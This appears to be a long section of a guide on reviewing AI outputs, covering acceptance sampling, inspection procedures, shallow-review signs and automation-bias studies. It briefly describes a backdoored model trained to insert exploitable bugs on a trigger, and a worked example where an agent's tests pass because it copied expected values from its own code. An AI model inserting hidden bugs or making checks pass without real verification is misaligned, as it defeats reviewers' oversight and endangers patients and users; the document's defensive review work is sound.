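For the sampled class, the team needs to decide how many outputs to read and what to do if some are defective. Acceptance sampling provides rules for both. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed tables for it at Bell Telephone Laboratories from the late 1920s. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* describes an early use during the Second World War, when the US military tested only a sample of its bullets because testing all of them would have left none to ship.

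Acceptance sampling starts with a lot, a batch of outputs from one stable process that the team accepts or rejects together. tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* suggests that one week's library updates from the same AI workflow could form a lot. The team reads a random sample and counts the defective outputs. If the count is no higher than the acceptance number, the whole lot passes.

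The choice of sampling plan depends on the acceptance quality limit, the highest defect rate that the organisation will routinely tolerate. The organisation must set this limit by weighing costs and harm, because it cannot be derived from statistics. The limit might be 4% for cosmetic faults in internal documents and 0.1% for wrong payments.

Consider the plan "inspect 80, accept if at most 2 are defective". If each output has a chance p of being defective, the chance that a lot passes is the sum of the chances of finding 0, 1 and 2 defective outputs:

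P(pass) = (1 − p)^80 + 80 × p × (1 − p)^79 + 3,160 × p² × (1 − p)^78

The factor 3,160 is the number of ways to choose 2 outputs from 80. At a defect rate of 1%, the three terms are 0.45, 0.36 and 0.14, so the lot passes about 95% of the time. The formula assumes that the sample is small compared with the lot, or that lots keep arriving from the same process.

A graph of the chance of passing against the true defect rate is called the operating characteristic curve. It shows how well a plan separates good lots from bad ones. The formula above assumes that reviewers notice every defect in the sample. If they notice only 70%, they see a defect rate of 0.7 × p, and bad lots pass more easily:

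| True defect rate | Chance of passing, all defects noticed | Chance of passing, 70% noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 98% |
| 2% | 78% | 90% |
| 3% | 57% | 76% |
| 5% | 23% | 47% |
| 8% | 4% | 17% |

Under this plan, a lot with five times the tolerated defect rate passes nearly one time in four if reviewers catch every defect, and almost half the time if they catch 70%. By the convention in *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an open textbook, a lot at the acceptance quality limit should fail no more than 5% of the time, and a lot with a defect rate the customer considers unacceptable should pass no more than 10% of the time. The plan meets the 10% standard only for lots with at least about 6.5% defective, or 9.3% if reviewers catch 70% of defects.

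A team that knows its detection probability can correct for the defects its reviewers miss. If that probability is 0.7, reading 114 outputs instead of 80 (80 divided by 0.7) restores the original pass rates of 95% for lots with 1% defective and 23% for lots with 5% defective. The team can also keep reading 80 outputs and pass a lot only if reviewers find at most 1 defective output. This restores the 23% pass rate for lots with 5% defective, but lowers the pass rate for lots with 1% defective to 89%.

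False alarms, by contrast, lower a lot's chance of passing. If reviewers notice 70% of real defects but also reject 2% of correct outputs, a lot with 1% defective passes only 64% of the time, compared with 98% if they raised no false alarms. At the 35% false alarm rate of See's weapons inspectors, nearly every lot would fail. Someone should therefore confirm each rejection before it counts against the lot.

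A sample's size matters far more than its share of the lot. The standard tables in *Attribute Sampling Plans* give a sample size of 125 for lots of 1,201 to 3,200 items and a limit of 1.5%, which is under 4% of the largest such lot. A rule such as "review 10% of everything" therefore gives weak evidence about small lots and takes more time than necessary on large ones.

### What happens after a lot fails

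When a sample fails, tianpan.co recommends that people review the whole lot, not just repair the defects in the sample, because the failure is evidence about the outputs nobody has read. For lots of 800 outputs, the team will read an average of 114 per lot if 1% are defective, because few lots fail, and 634 if 5% are defective. At 30 minutes each, reading 634 outputs takes 317 hours, or more than five weeks of work for the team of six. If the team doesn't have that time in reserve, it will need to discard the lot and have the AI system produce it again after someone has fixed the cause.

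Ghanem predicts that, at high volume, auditing a sample will catch more errors than asking people to approve every output, because people who approve hundreds of outputs stop checking them properly. Nobody has tested this prediction directly. Reviewers who read 10% of the outputs and catch 80% of the errors in them find only 8% of all errors, so approving every output would do worse only if approvers caught less than 8% of the errors. Sampling is much more likely to do better if each failed sample leads to a review of the whole batch it came from.

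The results should also affect how strictly the team inspects the next lots. Under the international standard ISO 2859-1, a customer starts with normal inspection and switches to tightened inspection when two of five consecutive lots fail. The customer can return to normal inspection after five consecutive lots pass. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example in which a lot passes normal inspection if a sample of 125 items contains at most 5 defective ones, while tightened inspection allows only 3.

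A supplier can earn reduced inspection through a points system. For a plan with an acceptance number of at least 2, each lot that would have passed under the next stricter quality limit adds 3 points, and any other lot resets the score to zero. Ten such lots in a row bring the score to 30, and the customer may then switch to reduced inspection if production is steady. In the same example, the switch reduces the sample size from 125 to 50.

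Small teams could use a simpler scheme from the same chapter. They read 20 outputs from each lot and normally pass the lot if at most 1 is defective. After a lot fails, they require a sample with no defective outputs until a lot passes. Over time, lots with 2% defective outputs pass 92% of the time, and lots with 8% pass 28% of the time. Without this stricter rule after a failure, those figures would be 94% and 52%, so teams using it reject many more bad lots without reading more outputs per lot.

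### What a clean sample proves

*Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) warns that a test with no critical failures puts an upper limit on the chance of failure but does not show that it is zero. This matters when a team is considering whether to stop reviewing a kind of output because it found no defects in a sample.

If the true defect rate is p and reviewers notice a share d of defects, the chance that n outputs all appear clean is (1 − d × p)^n. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small rates, it is approximately

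highest plausible defect rate = 3 / (n × d)

If a team reads 60 outputs and finds no defects, it cannot rule out a defect rate of about 5%, or one in 20, even if reviewers catch every defect. If they catch only 70% of defects, the upper limit on that rate rises to about 7%.

Showing that a defect rate is very low takes a lot of reading. To show that fewer than 0.1% of outputs are defective, reviewers must read about 3,000 and find no defects, or about 4,300 if they notice only 70% of defects. At 30 minutes per output, 3,000 outputs would take the team of six 25 weeks with no other work, and 4,300 would take 36 weeks. If they found even one defect, they would have to read more. The result would also apply only to the process that produced those outputs, which may have changed several times by then.

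### Deming's all-or-none rule

W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who worked with manufacturers, argued that for a stable process the cheapest policy is usually to inspect everything or nothing. Let p be the fraction of items that are defective, k1 the cost of inspecting one item, and k2 the cost of letting one defective item through. Leaving an item uninspected then costs p × k2 on average, so it is cheaper to inspect every item if p is greater than k1 / k2 and to inspect none if p is smaller.

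Deming's simple version assumes that inspectors find every defect. If they find only a share d, inspection saves d × p × k2, and the break-even defect rate rises to k1 / (d × k2).

Suppose a review costs $50 and an escaped defect costs $5,000. The break-even rate is 1% with perfect reviewers and 1.25% with a detection probability of 0.8. The weekly cost of reviews and escapes for 150 outputs would then be:

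| Defect rate | Review none | Review half | Review all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $3,750 | $6,000 | $8,250 |
| 2% | $15,000 | $12,750 | $10,500 |

Reviewing half of the outputs is never the cheapest choice. Sampling also does little to separate good lots from bad ones if the process is perfectly stable. Every lot then comes from a process with the same defect rate, so a lot that fails does so by chance, and its unread outputs are no worse than those in a lot that passed.

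But to apply the rule, the team must know p and know that it stays on one side of the break-even rate. The team can find this out by sampling. It can review every output in one class and only a sample of another, as long as the sample is large enough to show if that class's defect rate rises.

*Counting the Bandages* uses similar reasoning with time instead of money. There, a defect takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 minutes to repair and 10 hours to deal with if review misses it. The break-even defect rate is about 0.85%, and a team needs 352 clean drafts to show that its AI system is below that rate. If review catches only 70% of defects, the team needs about 500.

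In the paper's model, trusting the system too much also leads to larger losses than trusting it too little. When the true defect rate is far above the break-even rate, a reviewer who underestimates it tenfold loses almost five times as much as one who overestimates it tenfold. A team that is unsure of the defect rate should therefore lean towards full review.

### Where sampling fails

Sampling is nearly useless against rare catastrophes. If one output in 10,000 would cause a disaster, a sample of 80 has less than a 1% chance of including one. If the disaster would cost $10 million, skipping a $50 review costs $1,000 on average, so the team should review everything, as Deming's rule requires. Even then, the reviewer may miss the one output that matters. Preventing the disaster in another way is safer, for example by limiting the size of any payment the AI system can make.

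Mixing easy and hard outputs in one lot can also hide problems. Suppose 900 easy outputs have a defect rate of 1%, and 100 hard ones, perhaps in a rare language or from an unusual type of document, have a rate of 20%. Together they contain 29 defects, 20 of them among the hard outputs. The overall rate is 2.9%, and the mixed lot passes the 80-output plan nearly 60% of the time. If the team had treated the hard outputs as a separate lot, a sample of 20 would have contained at least one defect about 99% of the time.

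An update to the model also creates a new process, and a new prompt or a change in the documents the model uses can do the same. A good record from before the update should no longer justify reduced inspection. If an update raises the defect rate from 1% to 5%, each later lot fails the example plan with a probability of 77%, or 53% if reviewers notice 70% of defects. With weekly lots and a 53% probability, the team would wait almost two weeks on average for a warning, and longer with smaller samples. Returning to normal or tightened inspection after each known update reduces the damage, but a provider may also change a model without telling its customers.

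Sampling plans also assume that defects are accidental. One harmful change hidden among 1,000 harmless ones has an 8% chance of appearing in a random sample of 80. An attacker who knows that reviewers look only at large changes can avoid review by keeping the harmful change small. Reviewers should therefore draw the sample at random after the outputs are final, so nobody can predict which ones they will read.

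The AI system itself could introduce such defects. Ghanem cites an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert exploitable bugs when a particular trigger appeared, and the model kept doing so after safety training. Reviewers could not learn what such a model does with the trigger by checking outputs produced without it, however many were clean. Outputs that an attacker could influence therefore need full review or an independent test if a defect would be serious, even if similar outputs have had a good record.

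### Checking part of a long document

Reviewers face the same problem within a single document when it contains more claims than they can check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* works out how much a partial check proves. Suppose a document has n claims, of which f are false, and the reviewer checks b of them at random. The chance that the reviewer picks none of the false claims is

C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

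where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If 2 of 40 claims are false and the reviewer checks 5, the document passes 76% of the time.

The paper then calculates how likely a document that passes is to be sound. Suppose that half of all documents are sound and the other half contain 2 false claims each. If the reviewer checks 5 claims in a 10-claim document and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the document is sound rises from 50% to 82%. In an 80-claim document, the same check raises it only to 53%. Experiments with documents assembled from labelled claims closely matched these figures.

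The paper's formula also gives the number of claims to check. For 80% confidence that a document is sound, the reviewer must check 5 of 10 claims or 40 of 80. For 90% confidence, the reviewer must check 7 of 10 or 53 of 80. When only a few claims are false, the number to check grows roughly in proportion to the document's length. Even one false claim may be too many in a safety report. When inspecting a lot, however, the team tolerates a certain share of defective outputs, which a fixed sample can estimate whatever the lot's size.

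These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every false claim. If the reviewer recognises only 70% of them, checking 40 of 80 claims gives 70% confidence instead of 80%, and the reviewer would need to check 57 to reach 80%.

The model also gives all claims equal weight and selects them at random. A reviewer who knows the subject can do better by checking every claim that the conclusion depends on and sampling the rest. In the Idaho draft, such a reviewer would have checked the reactor's power, because other parts of a safety analysis depend on it. If the sample contains an error, the reviewer should treat the document like a failed lot and check the remaining claims.

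## Reading an output thoroughly and recognising shallow review

Choosing the right outputs to review helps only if someone reads them properly. The software industry has studied this problem since the 1970s, when Michael Fagan at IBM introduced formal inspection, a close reading by a small group.

### Fagan's procedure

Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), recommended a team of about four. A moderator runs the inspection and ideally comes from an unrelated project, to stay objective. The other members are the designer, the programmer who wrote the code and a tester, and each reads with their own job in mind. The work goes through six steps:

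- At entry, the moderator checks that the work is ready. Code must already compile without errors, so people don't spend time on mistakes that a machine can find.
- In the overview, the designer explains what the program is for and how it works. Fagan thought this necessary for designs but not for code.
- During preparation, each member studies the material alone, mainly to understand it. They also study a list of the errors that recent inspections found most often.
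- At the meeting, one member paraphrases the whole program, covering every branch, while the others look for errors. The moderator records each error and moves on. Nobody discusses solutions, because Fagan believed that a team works best with one objective at a time. Sessions last at most two hours, since teams find fewer errors after that.
- In rework, the author corrects the errors.
- In follow-up, the moderator checks every correction. If the author has changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

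NASA's *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists* adds a safeguard against shallow reading. Before the meeting, the moderator finds out how much each inspector has prepared and postpones the meeting if they have not prepared enough.

Fagan also insisted that managers never use the results to appraise programmers. NASA advises managers to stay away from the meeting so that nobody fears the defect counts will be used against them.

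### What inspections find and what they cost

Fagan reported that at the insurer Aetna, inspections of a 4,439-statement program found 82% of all the errors discovered by the end of its first six months in use. The true share may be lower, because the total excludes errors that nobody noticed.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) adopted software inspections in 1987. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, by Kelly, Sherif and Hops, covers 203 inspections from five JPL projects over the next three years. Of these, 34 were of code and the rest were of requirements, designs and test documents. On average, five people spent a total of 28 hours inspecting 35 pages and found 4 major defects, which would have made the system fail or miss a requirement, and 13 minor ones.

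Finding and fixing a defect through inspection took 1.6 hours on average, while a recent project at the laboratory had needed 5 to 17 hours to fix one during formal testing. That comparison overstates the advantage of inspection, because three-quarters of the defects were minor. Counting only major defects, the average was 6.6 hours per defect, near the lower end of the range for testing.

In *A Review of Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) found similar problems in many studies of inspection. Researchers often assumed that every defect found by inspectors would otherwise have reached customers, or would have cost as much to find in testing as the average defect. But testing would have caught some of these defects anyway, and many others did not affect how the program ran. Researchers also tended to ignore the delay that inspections cause. One release of an AT&T telephone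 switch could need 1,500 inspections, which they estimated lengthened the schedule from 60 weeks to 70.

### How fast to read

For complex system software, Fagan suggested covering 125 lines of code per hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. A later IBM study by Buck, which Porter and colleagues describe, gives this some support. It compared 106 inspections of the same piece of code, so differences in the code cannot explain the results. Teams that covered fewer than 125 lines per hour found significantly more defects, while teams of three, four and five did equally well. However, the study was not a controlled experiment, and the slower teams may have found more defects because careful people read more slowly.

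The right speed also depends on the material. The Aetna inspectors prepared at 709 lines per hour, more than five times Fagan's rate, and still found 82% of the known errors in a fairly simple business program.

McCann, in *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?*, modelled the relationship with simulated data that resemble a confidential Lockheed Martin project. If R is the number of lines covered per hour of preparation, then

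share of known defects that the inspection finds = 1 − 0.00075 × R

At 91 lines per hour, the inspection finds 93% of the defects eventually discovered, compared with 78% at 300 lines per hour. The formula gives zero at about 1,330 lines per hour, and McCann warns against using it near either extreme.

In McCann's model, a 600-line program contains 24 defects. A team that prepares at 300 lines per hour misses 5.4 of them, and a team that prepares at 91 lines per hour misses 1.6. The slower team spends 18 more hours on preparation and meetings but saves about 60 hours of testing and repair.

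NASA later tested its own recommendations on real projects. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, found that inspections within the recommended page rate found an average of 13.8 defects, compared with 6.5 for the others. Inspections with the recommended team size found an average of 14.0, compared with 7.0 for the others. Inspections that followed either recommendation took more total staff time and found fewer defects per hour.

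The result for team size is doubtful, because teams of the recommended size found fewer defects per page. They may have found more in total only because they had more to read. The page-rate result remained when defects were counted per page, but it disappeared in the data from 1995 onwards, where the averages were 4.4 and 4.1. Only 23 of those later inspections had followed the recommended rate, too few to show whether it made a difference.

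### The patent examiners

More persuasive evidence that a lack of time weakens review comes from the US patent office. Naito's point about patent examiners' hours rests on a study by Frakes and Wasserman (2017), *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, which followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. Each promotion cut the time allowed per application by 10% to 15%, so the researchers could compare the same examiner's decisions with more and less time.

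After these promotions, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more patents. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) reports that examiners at pay grade 14, who get about half as much time as those at grade 7, had a 29% higher grant rate. Greater experience does not seem to explain the difference. Written Description (2014), a patent law blog, reports that experienced examiners grant fewer patents once the study accounts for time. The data covered 1.4 million applications.

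The law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject it will tend to grant it. Reviewers of AI outputs also usually approve whatever they find no fault with, so giving them less time should lead to more approvals.

The size of the effect probably does not transfer to the review of AI outputs. Frakes and Wasserman put the average patent examination at 19 hours, much of it spent searching for earlier inventions, while many AI outputs take minutes to check. They also measured grants rather than proven mistakes, and they count the extra grants as errors because they assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

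An organisation can require reviewers to record evidence that an output is correct before they approve it. A shortage of time will then produce a queue, which a manager can see, instead of hasty approvals.

### Meetings and reading techniques

Fagan expected reviewers to find most of the errors in the meeting. Lawrence Votta tested this at AT&T and found that in design inspections, reviewers discovered only about 5% of the defects in meetings and already knew of the rest before they met.

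A later experiment at the same company, by then called Lucent, had a different result. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, ran 88 inspections of a product under development and assigned team sizes at random. Reviewers found 30% of the defects in meetings. Teams of two found as many defects as teams of four, and single reviewers found fewer.

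In *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, McCarthy, Porter and colleagues tried to explain the conflict over inspection meetings. They found that some developers searched for defects during preparation, while others only familiarised themselves with the code and left the search for the meeting. Of the defects first found in meetings that could be checked against field notes, only 30% had come out of a visible discussion. The meetings may have helped mainly by making people look at the code again.

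McCarthy and colleagues had 21 students inspect software requirements in teams of three. Teams that studied the document and then searched for defects in a meeting found 19% of the known defects. Teams whose members searched alone and then met found 23%, and teams whose members searched alone twice, without meeting, found 46%. The trial was small, with 13 team inspections by students, but it suggests that an organisation with few reviewer hours should prioritise a second careful reading over a meeting.

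The instructions reviewers are given also affect how many defects they find. Porter and colleagues describe an experiment with 48 students in 16 teams. Some students read a requirements document however they liked, some used a general checklist, and some followed a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of defect. Each member of a scenario team had a different scenario. The scenario teams found the most defects, and the checklist teams did no better than those with no method. The scenario readers found more defects of their assigned class without missing more of the others.

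Assigning each reader a perspective, such as that of the tester or the operator, works on a similar principle. Each reader has particular work to do, instead of everyone using a checklist to look for everything. The tester, for example, has to work out how to test each requirement and will notice if one is too vague to test. Checklists remain useful as reminders of things that are easy to forget.

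Reviewers may also need to learn how to read the work they review. In a study by Rifkin and Deimel, one of three development groups received a day and a half of training in understanding programs. Defects reported by that group's customers fell by 90%, while the other two groups saw no change. Because only one group was trained, something else about that group could explain the drop.

### Adapting the procedure to AI outputs

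In *Inspections in Application Development* (1977), IBM told each site to adapt Fagan's checklists, time estimates and criteria for repeating an inspection. Reviewing AI outputs requires further adaptation, because a machine can produce hundreds of lines in minutes.

The simplest change is to limit how much is reviewed at once. At Fagan's meeting rate, a two-hour session covers 300 lines, which was also the usual limit at Lucent. For documents, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory advised moderators to cover no more than 40 pages in a meeting. Splitting a large code change used to take up a programmer's time, but an AI agent can do it with little effort. Each part should make sense by itself, and someone must still check that the parts work together.

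The reviewer also needs a written specification. The person who requests the output should write it before the AI system starts, because a specification that the system derives from its own output will reproduce any mistakes in that output. That person can also take the author's place in the inspection and answer questions about what the output should do. The AI system can answer questions too, but its answers need checking like any other output.

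Reviewers should receive test results and sources with the output. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that reviewers need evidence that could prove the output wrong. An explanation from the agent can help them find the important claims, but it does not verify them. For a change to access rights, useful evidence would be a test of whether the system refuses everyone who should not have access. Passing tests can still mislead, since an agent that misunderstands the task may repeat its mistake in both the program and the tests. The expected results should therefore come from a source other than the agent. Jarmak acknowledges that most research on human oversight predates agents that work on long tasks, so this advice is plausible but largely untested on them.

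When checking a written report, the reviewer traces each important claim to its evidence. The AI system can list the claims with the page or calculation cited for each one, but the reviewer has to open the source and check that it supports the claim, because a real citation can accompany a claim that the cited page contradicts.

Missing content is the hardest defect to see, because nothing on the page looks wrong. It is also common. About half of the errors that inspectors found at Aetna were logic errors, and most of those were things the programmers had left out. A reviewer who reads only the output will check only what is there, so to find omissions, the reviewer should start from the specification and look for where the output meets each requirement.

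A list of common defects helps with this search. In *Full Life-Cycle Defect Management Assessment*, Shull, Feldman and colleagues (2007) drew up categories of defects from NASA inspection records. For requirements, the categories include completeness, consistency and testability. For code, they include logic errors, faulty connections with other systems, and failure to check for error conditions.

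### A worked example

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to add a new drug to its dosing program. The drug and the numbers are invented. The hospital's pharmacist writes the specification:

1. The daily dose is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to a limit of 400 mg.
2. After applying the limit, halve the dose if the patient's kidney score is 30 or lower.
3. Give no dose if the kidney test is more than 48 hours old.
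4. Accept weights from both ward systems, one of which records pounds.

The agent returns 600 lines, of which 350 are the program and 250 are tests. All the tests pass, but the program has four defects:

| Defect | Effect |
|---|---|
| It halves the dose before applying the limit | A 120 kg patient with a low kidney score gets 300 mg instead of 200 mg |
| It halves the dose only if the score is below 30 | A patient with a score of exactly 30 gets twice the right dose |
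| It treats pounds as kilograms | A 20 kg child, recorded as 44 pounds, gets 220 mg instead of 100 mg |
| It does not check the age of the kidney test | A patient whose kidneys have since got worse may get a full dose |

The tests pass because the agent copied the expected doses from the program's own results.

A reviewer with 10 minutes reads the agent's summary, sees that the tests passed and scrolls through the code. The reviewer asks for a clearer variable name and approves the change. This works out to 3,600 lines per hour, 29 times Fagan's preparation rate. With luck, the reviewer might notice "below 30", but only by remembering the exact rule. The missing check is almost impossible to find this way.

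In a planned inspection, the moderator first asks the agent to split the change into two parts of about 300 lines, one for calculating doses and one for collecting patient data. The agent must also supply a table linking each rule to the code that implements it and to a test. The moderator notices that the expected doses in the tests have no source, so the pharmacist works out ten doses by hand. These include doses for a very heavy patient with a low kidney score and for a patient whose score is exactly 30, both of which the program gets wrong.

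Two people then read all 600 lines. The pharmacist follows imaginary patients through the program, while a programmer follows the data from the ward systems. The programmer opens the manual for the older ward system, which is not part of the change, and discovers that the program never converts pounds. The pharmacist looks up the line that the agent's table gives for the 48-hour rule and finds that this line checks that a kidney test exists but not when the hospital did it.

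At 125 lines per hour, each reader needs 4.8 hours, so the two need 9.6 hours. They then meet with the moderator for an hour to combine their lists, which adds 3 hours of staff time. The moderator spends another 2 hours on the entry check and follow-up. The total is 14.6 hours, nearly 90 times as long as the skim.

The agent then corrects the program. McCann, using figures from the software researcher Capers Jones, estimates that about 8% of fixes introduce a new defect, so someone has to read the corrections. If the agent changes 25 lines, or 4% of the total, the moderator can check only those lines under Fagan's rule. If it rewrites 60 lines, the team must inspect the whole program again. The moderator should therefore ask for the smallest change that fixes the defects.

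The example is tidier than a real inspection. If the readers had an 82% chance of finding each defect, as at Aetna, they would find all four only 45% of the time. Inspection also takes so long that the team of six from the earlier examples, with 60 hours a week, could do four inspections a week and nothing else. The team should keep this method for outputs that could do serious harm.

### Signs of shallow review

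A manager who wants to know whether someone read an output properly usually has only indirect signs to go on:

- The reviewer approves very quickly. A speed of 3,600 lines per hour is hard to defend for new dosing code, but it may be reasonable if 550 of the 600 lines are a list of drug names copied from an approved file. A long review time proves little either, because the reviewer may have left the page open during lunch.
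- The reviewer asks no questions and makes no comments. This is normal when most outputs are sound. If 2% of 1,000 outputs are defective and careful reviewers catch 80% of the defects, 984 reviews will still find nothing. If careless reviewers catch only 10%, 998 will find nothing. A single silent review therefore says very little, though a long run of them could mean either good outputs or tired reviewers.
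- The reviewer comments only on style. Porter and colleagues found that 60% of the issues raised in the meetings at Lucent concerned style or ease of maintenance, 22% needed no change, and only 18% were true defects. At that rate, a proper inspection that raises five issues has a 37% chance of including no true defect.
- The reviewer never opens the sources or test results. This is a stronger warning when the output depends on them, but the reviewer may know the source well or have a printed copy. Opening a file also doesn't prove that anyone read it.

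Jarmak recommends using signals like these to decide where to test a change in the review process, not to conclude that a reviewer was careless. Fagan's warning about appraisals applies here. If managers judge reviewers by these signals, reviewers can leave pages open for longer and add a few needless questions. Planting known errors in the queue measures detection more directly.

For a single review, a better test is to ask something the reviewer can answer only after studying the output. David Parnas and David Weiss developed a method called active design review, in which they gave reviewers such questions and sometimes asked them to write a short piece of code that used the design. For the dosing change, the moderator could ask what dose a 120 kg patient with a kidney score of 25 would get, and which lines produce it. A reviewer could pass the question to an AI model, so it is best to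 ask in person.

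## Why reviewers accept wrong AI outputs

A reviewer can have plenty of time, open every source and still approve a wrong output. Psychologists have described four mechanisms that could cause this. They can occur together, but they need different remedies. A rest break, for example, does little to help a reviewer who trusts the AI too much.

| Mechanism | What brings it on | How an experiment can isolate it |
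|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The answer comes from a machine | Present the same answer under a person's name |
| Loss of vigilance | Long watching while little happens | Compare the first half-hour with later ones |
| Prevalence effect | Defects are rare | Change the share of defective items |
| Anchoring | The reviewer has already seen an answer | Show the answer before or after the reviewer's own judgement |

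### Trusting the machine

Psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, in research on pilots and their computerised aids. A pilot makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem because no alarm sounded. Reviewers of AI outputs can make both errors, for example by accepting an agent's wrong explanation of a bug, or by overlooking a security flaw because the agent's summary lists no risks.

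*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits before the term existed. A company automates a process because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the machine. The computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, and weighs them faster, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because, if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator should know which ones to reject.

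Bainbridge also argued that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A tick-box approval form probably has the same weakness.

However, the impossible task was a real-time check. Someone reviewing a safety report or a code change can usually stop to open a source or run a test. They face the same difficulty only when the organisation gives them no time to do so.

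### Losing attention

Norman Mackworth studied vigilance in Britain in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in regular steps and to report its occasional double steps. Their detection rate fell within the first half-hour. Bainbridge cited this work and concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

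That limit may not apply to reading documents. Mackworth's signals vanished within moments, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a radiologist or baggage screener studies an image that stays on the screen until they move on. A reviewer whose attention lapses can likewise reread the page, if they notice the lapse. Fagan's two-hour limit for inspection meetings is probably a better guide for reviewing documents.

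### Missing what is rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search pictures of objects for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this prevalence effect in many other tasks. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

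People are also more likely to miss a type of target when that type is rare. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly finds missing tests in agent-written code could therefore still overlook a rare security flaw.

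*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that when targets are rare, people can still tell them from harmless objects about as well as when they are common. However, they demand more evidence before reporting a target, and they may also stop searching sooner.

A simple model shows how much the first change can increase misses. Suppose a reviewer gives each output a suspicion score. Sound outputs average 0 and defective ones 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the reviewer rejects everything above 1, they catch 93% of defects and reject 16% of sound outputs. If they raise the threshold to 2, they catch 69% of defects and reject 2% of sound outputs. The share of defects missed rises from 7% to 31%, close to Wolfe's result, although the scores are as informative as before.

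A higher threshold for flagging outputs can be sensible because, among 1,000 outputs with 10 defects, it avoids about 135 false alarms and lets about 2.4 more defects through. It saves money if a missed defect costs less than about 56 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $50 and a missed defect costs $5,000, the ratio is 100, so the reviewer should keep the lower threshold even if the false alarms become tedious.

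Lapses of attention may explain part of the prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that participants missed the rare targets mainly because their minds wandered.

The prevalence effect also depends on feedback. In many experiments, participants learn after every trial whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and blood cells in which the effect appeared only with such feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and started counting borderline items as targets when real ones became rare.

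The laboratory figures may overstate the effect on reviewers of AI outputs, because these reviewers seldom get immediate feedback. But they may treat the absence of complaints as feedback. If nobody discovers a defect that a reviewer missed, the reviewer will remember the approval as correct and conclude that defects are rarer than they are.

### Starting from an answer

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Trust in the source cannot explain this difference, because nobody had a reason to think that the number on the wheel was related to the answer.

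Reviewers usually see the AI's answer before forming their own. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) note in *Do as AI say* that doctors typically look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice. A doctor who sees an AI diagnosis first may instead look mainly for signs that confirm it.

### The trial with 44 physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who should have been relatively hard to mislead, because all had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

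The trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive the model's recommendations unchanged and another 22 to receive recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. According to the registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, they meant these errors to be subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

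Another registration of the trial, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes the scoring. For each case, doctors listed three likely diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received.

Doctors who saw unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those who saw recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For choosing the most likely diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

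These averages include three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. If the 30% of doctors who did not consult ChatGPT were unaffected, the drop among those who did was about 40 points.

Qazi and colleagues attributed the loss to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source lowers diagnostic accuracy. On this view, the doctors might have done just as badly if a colleague had given them the same wrong advice.

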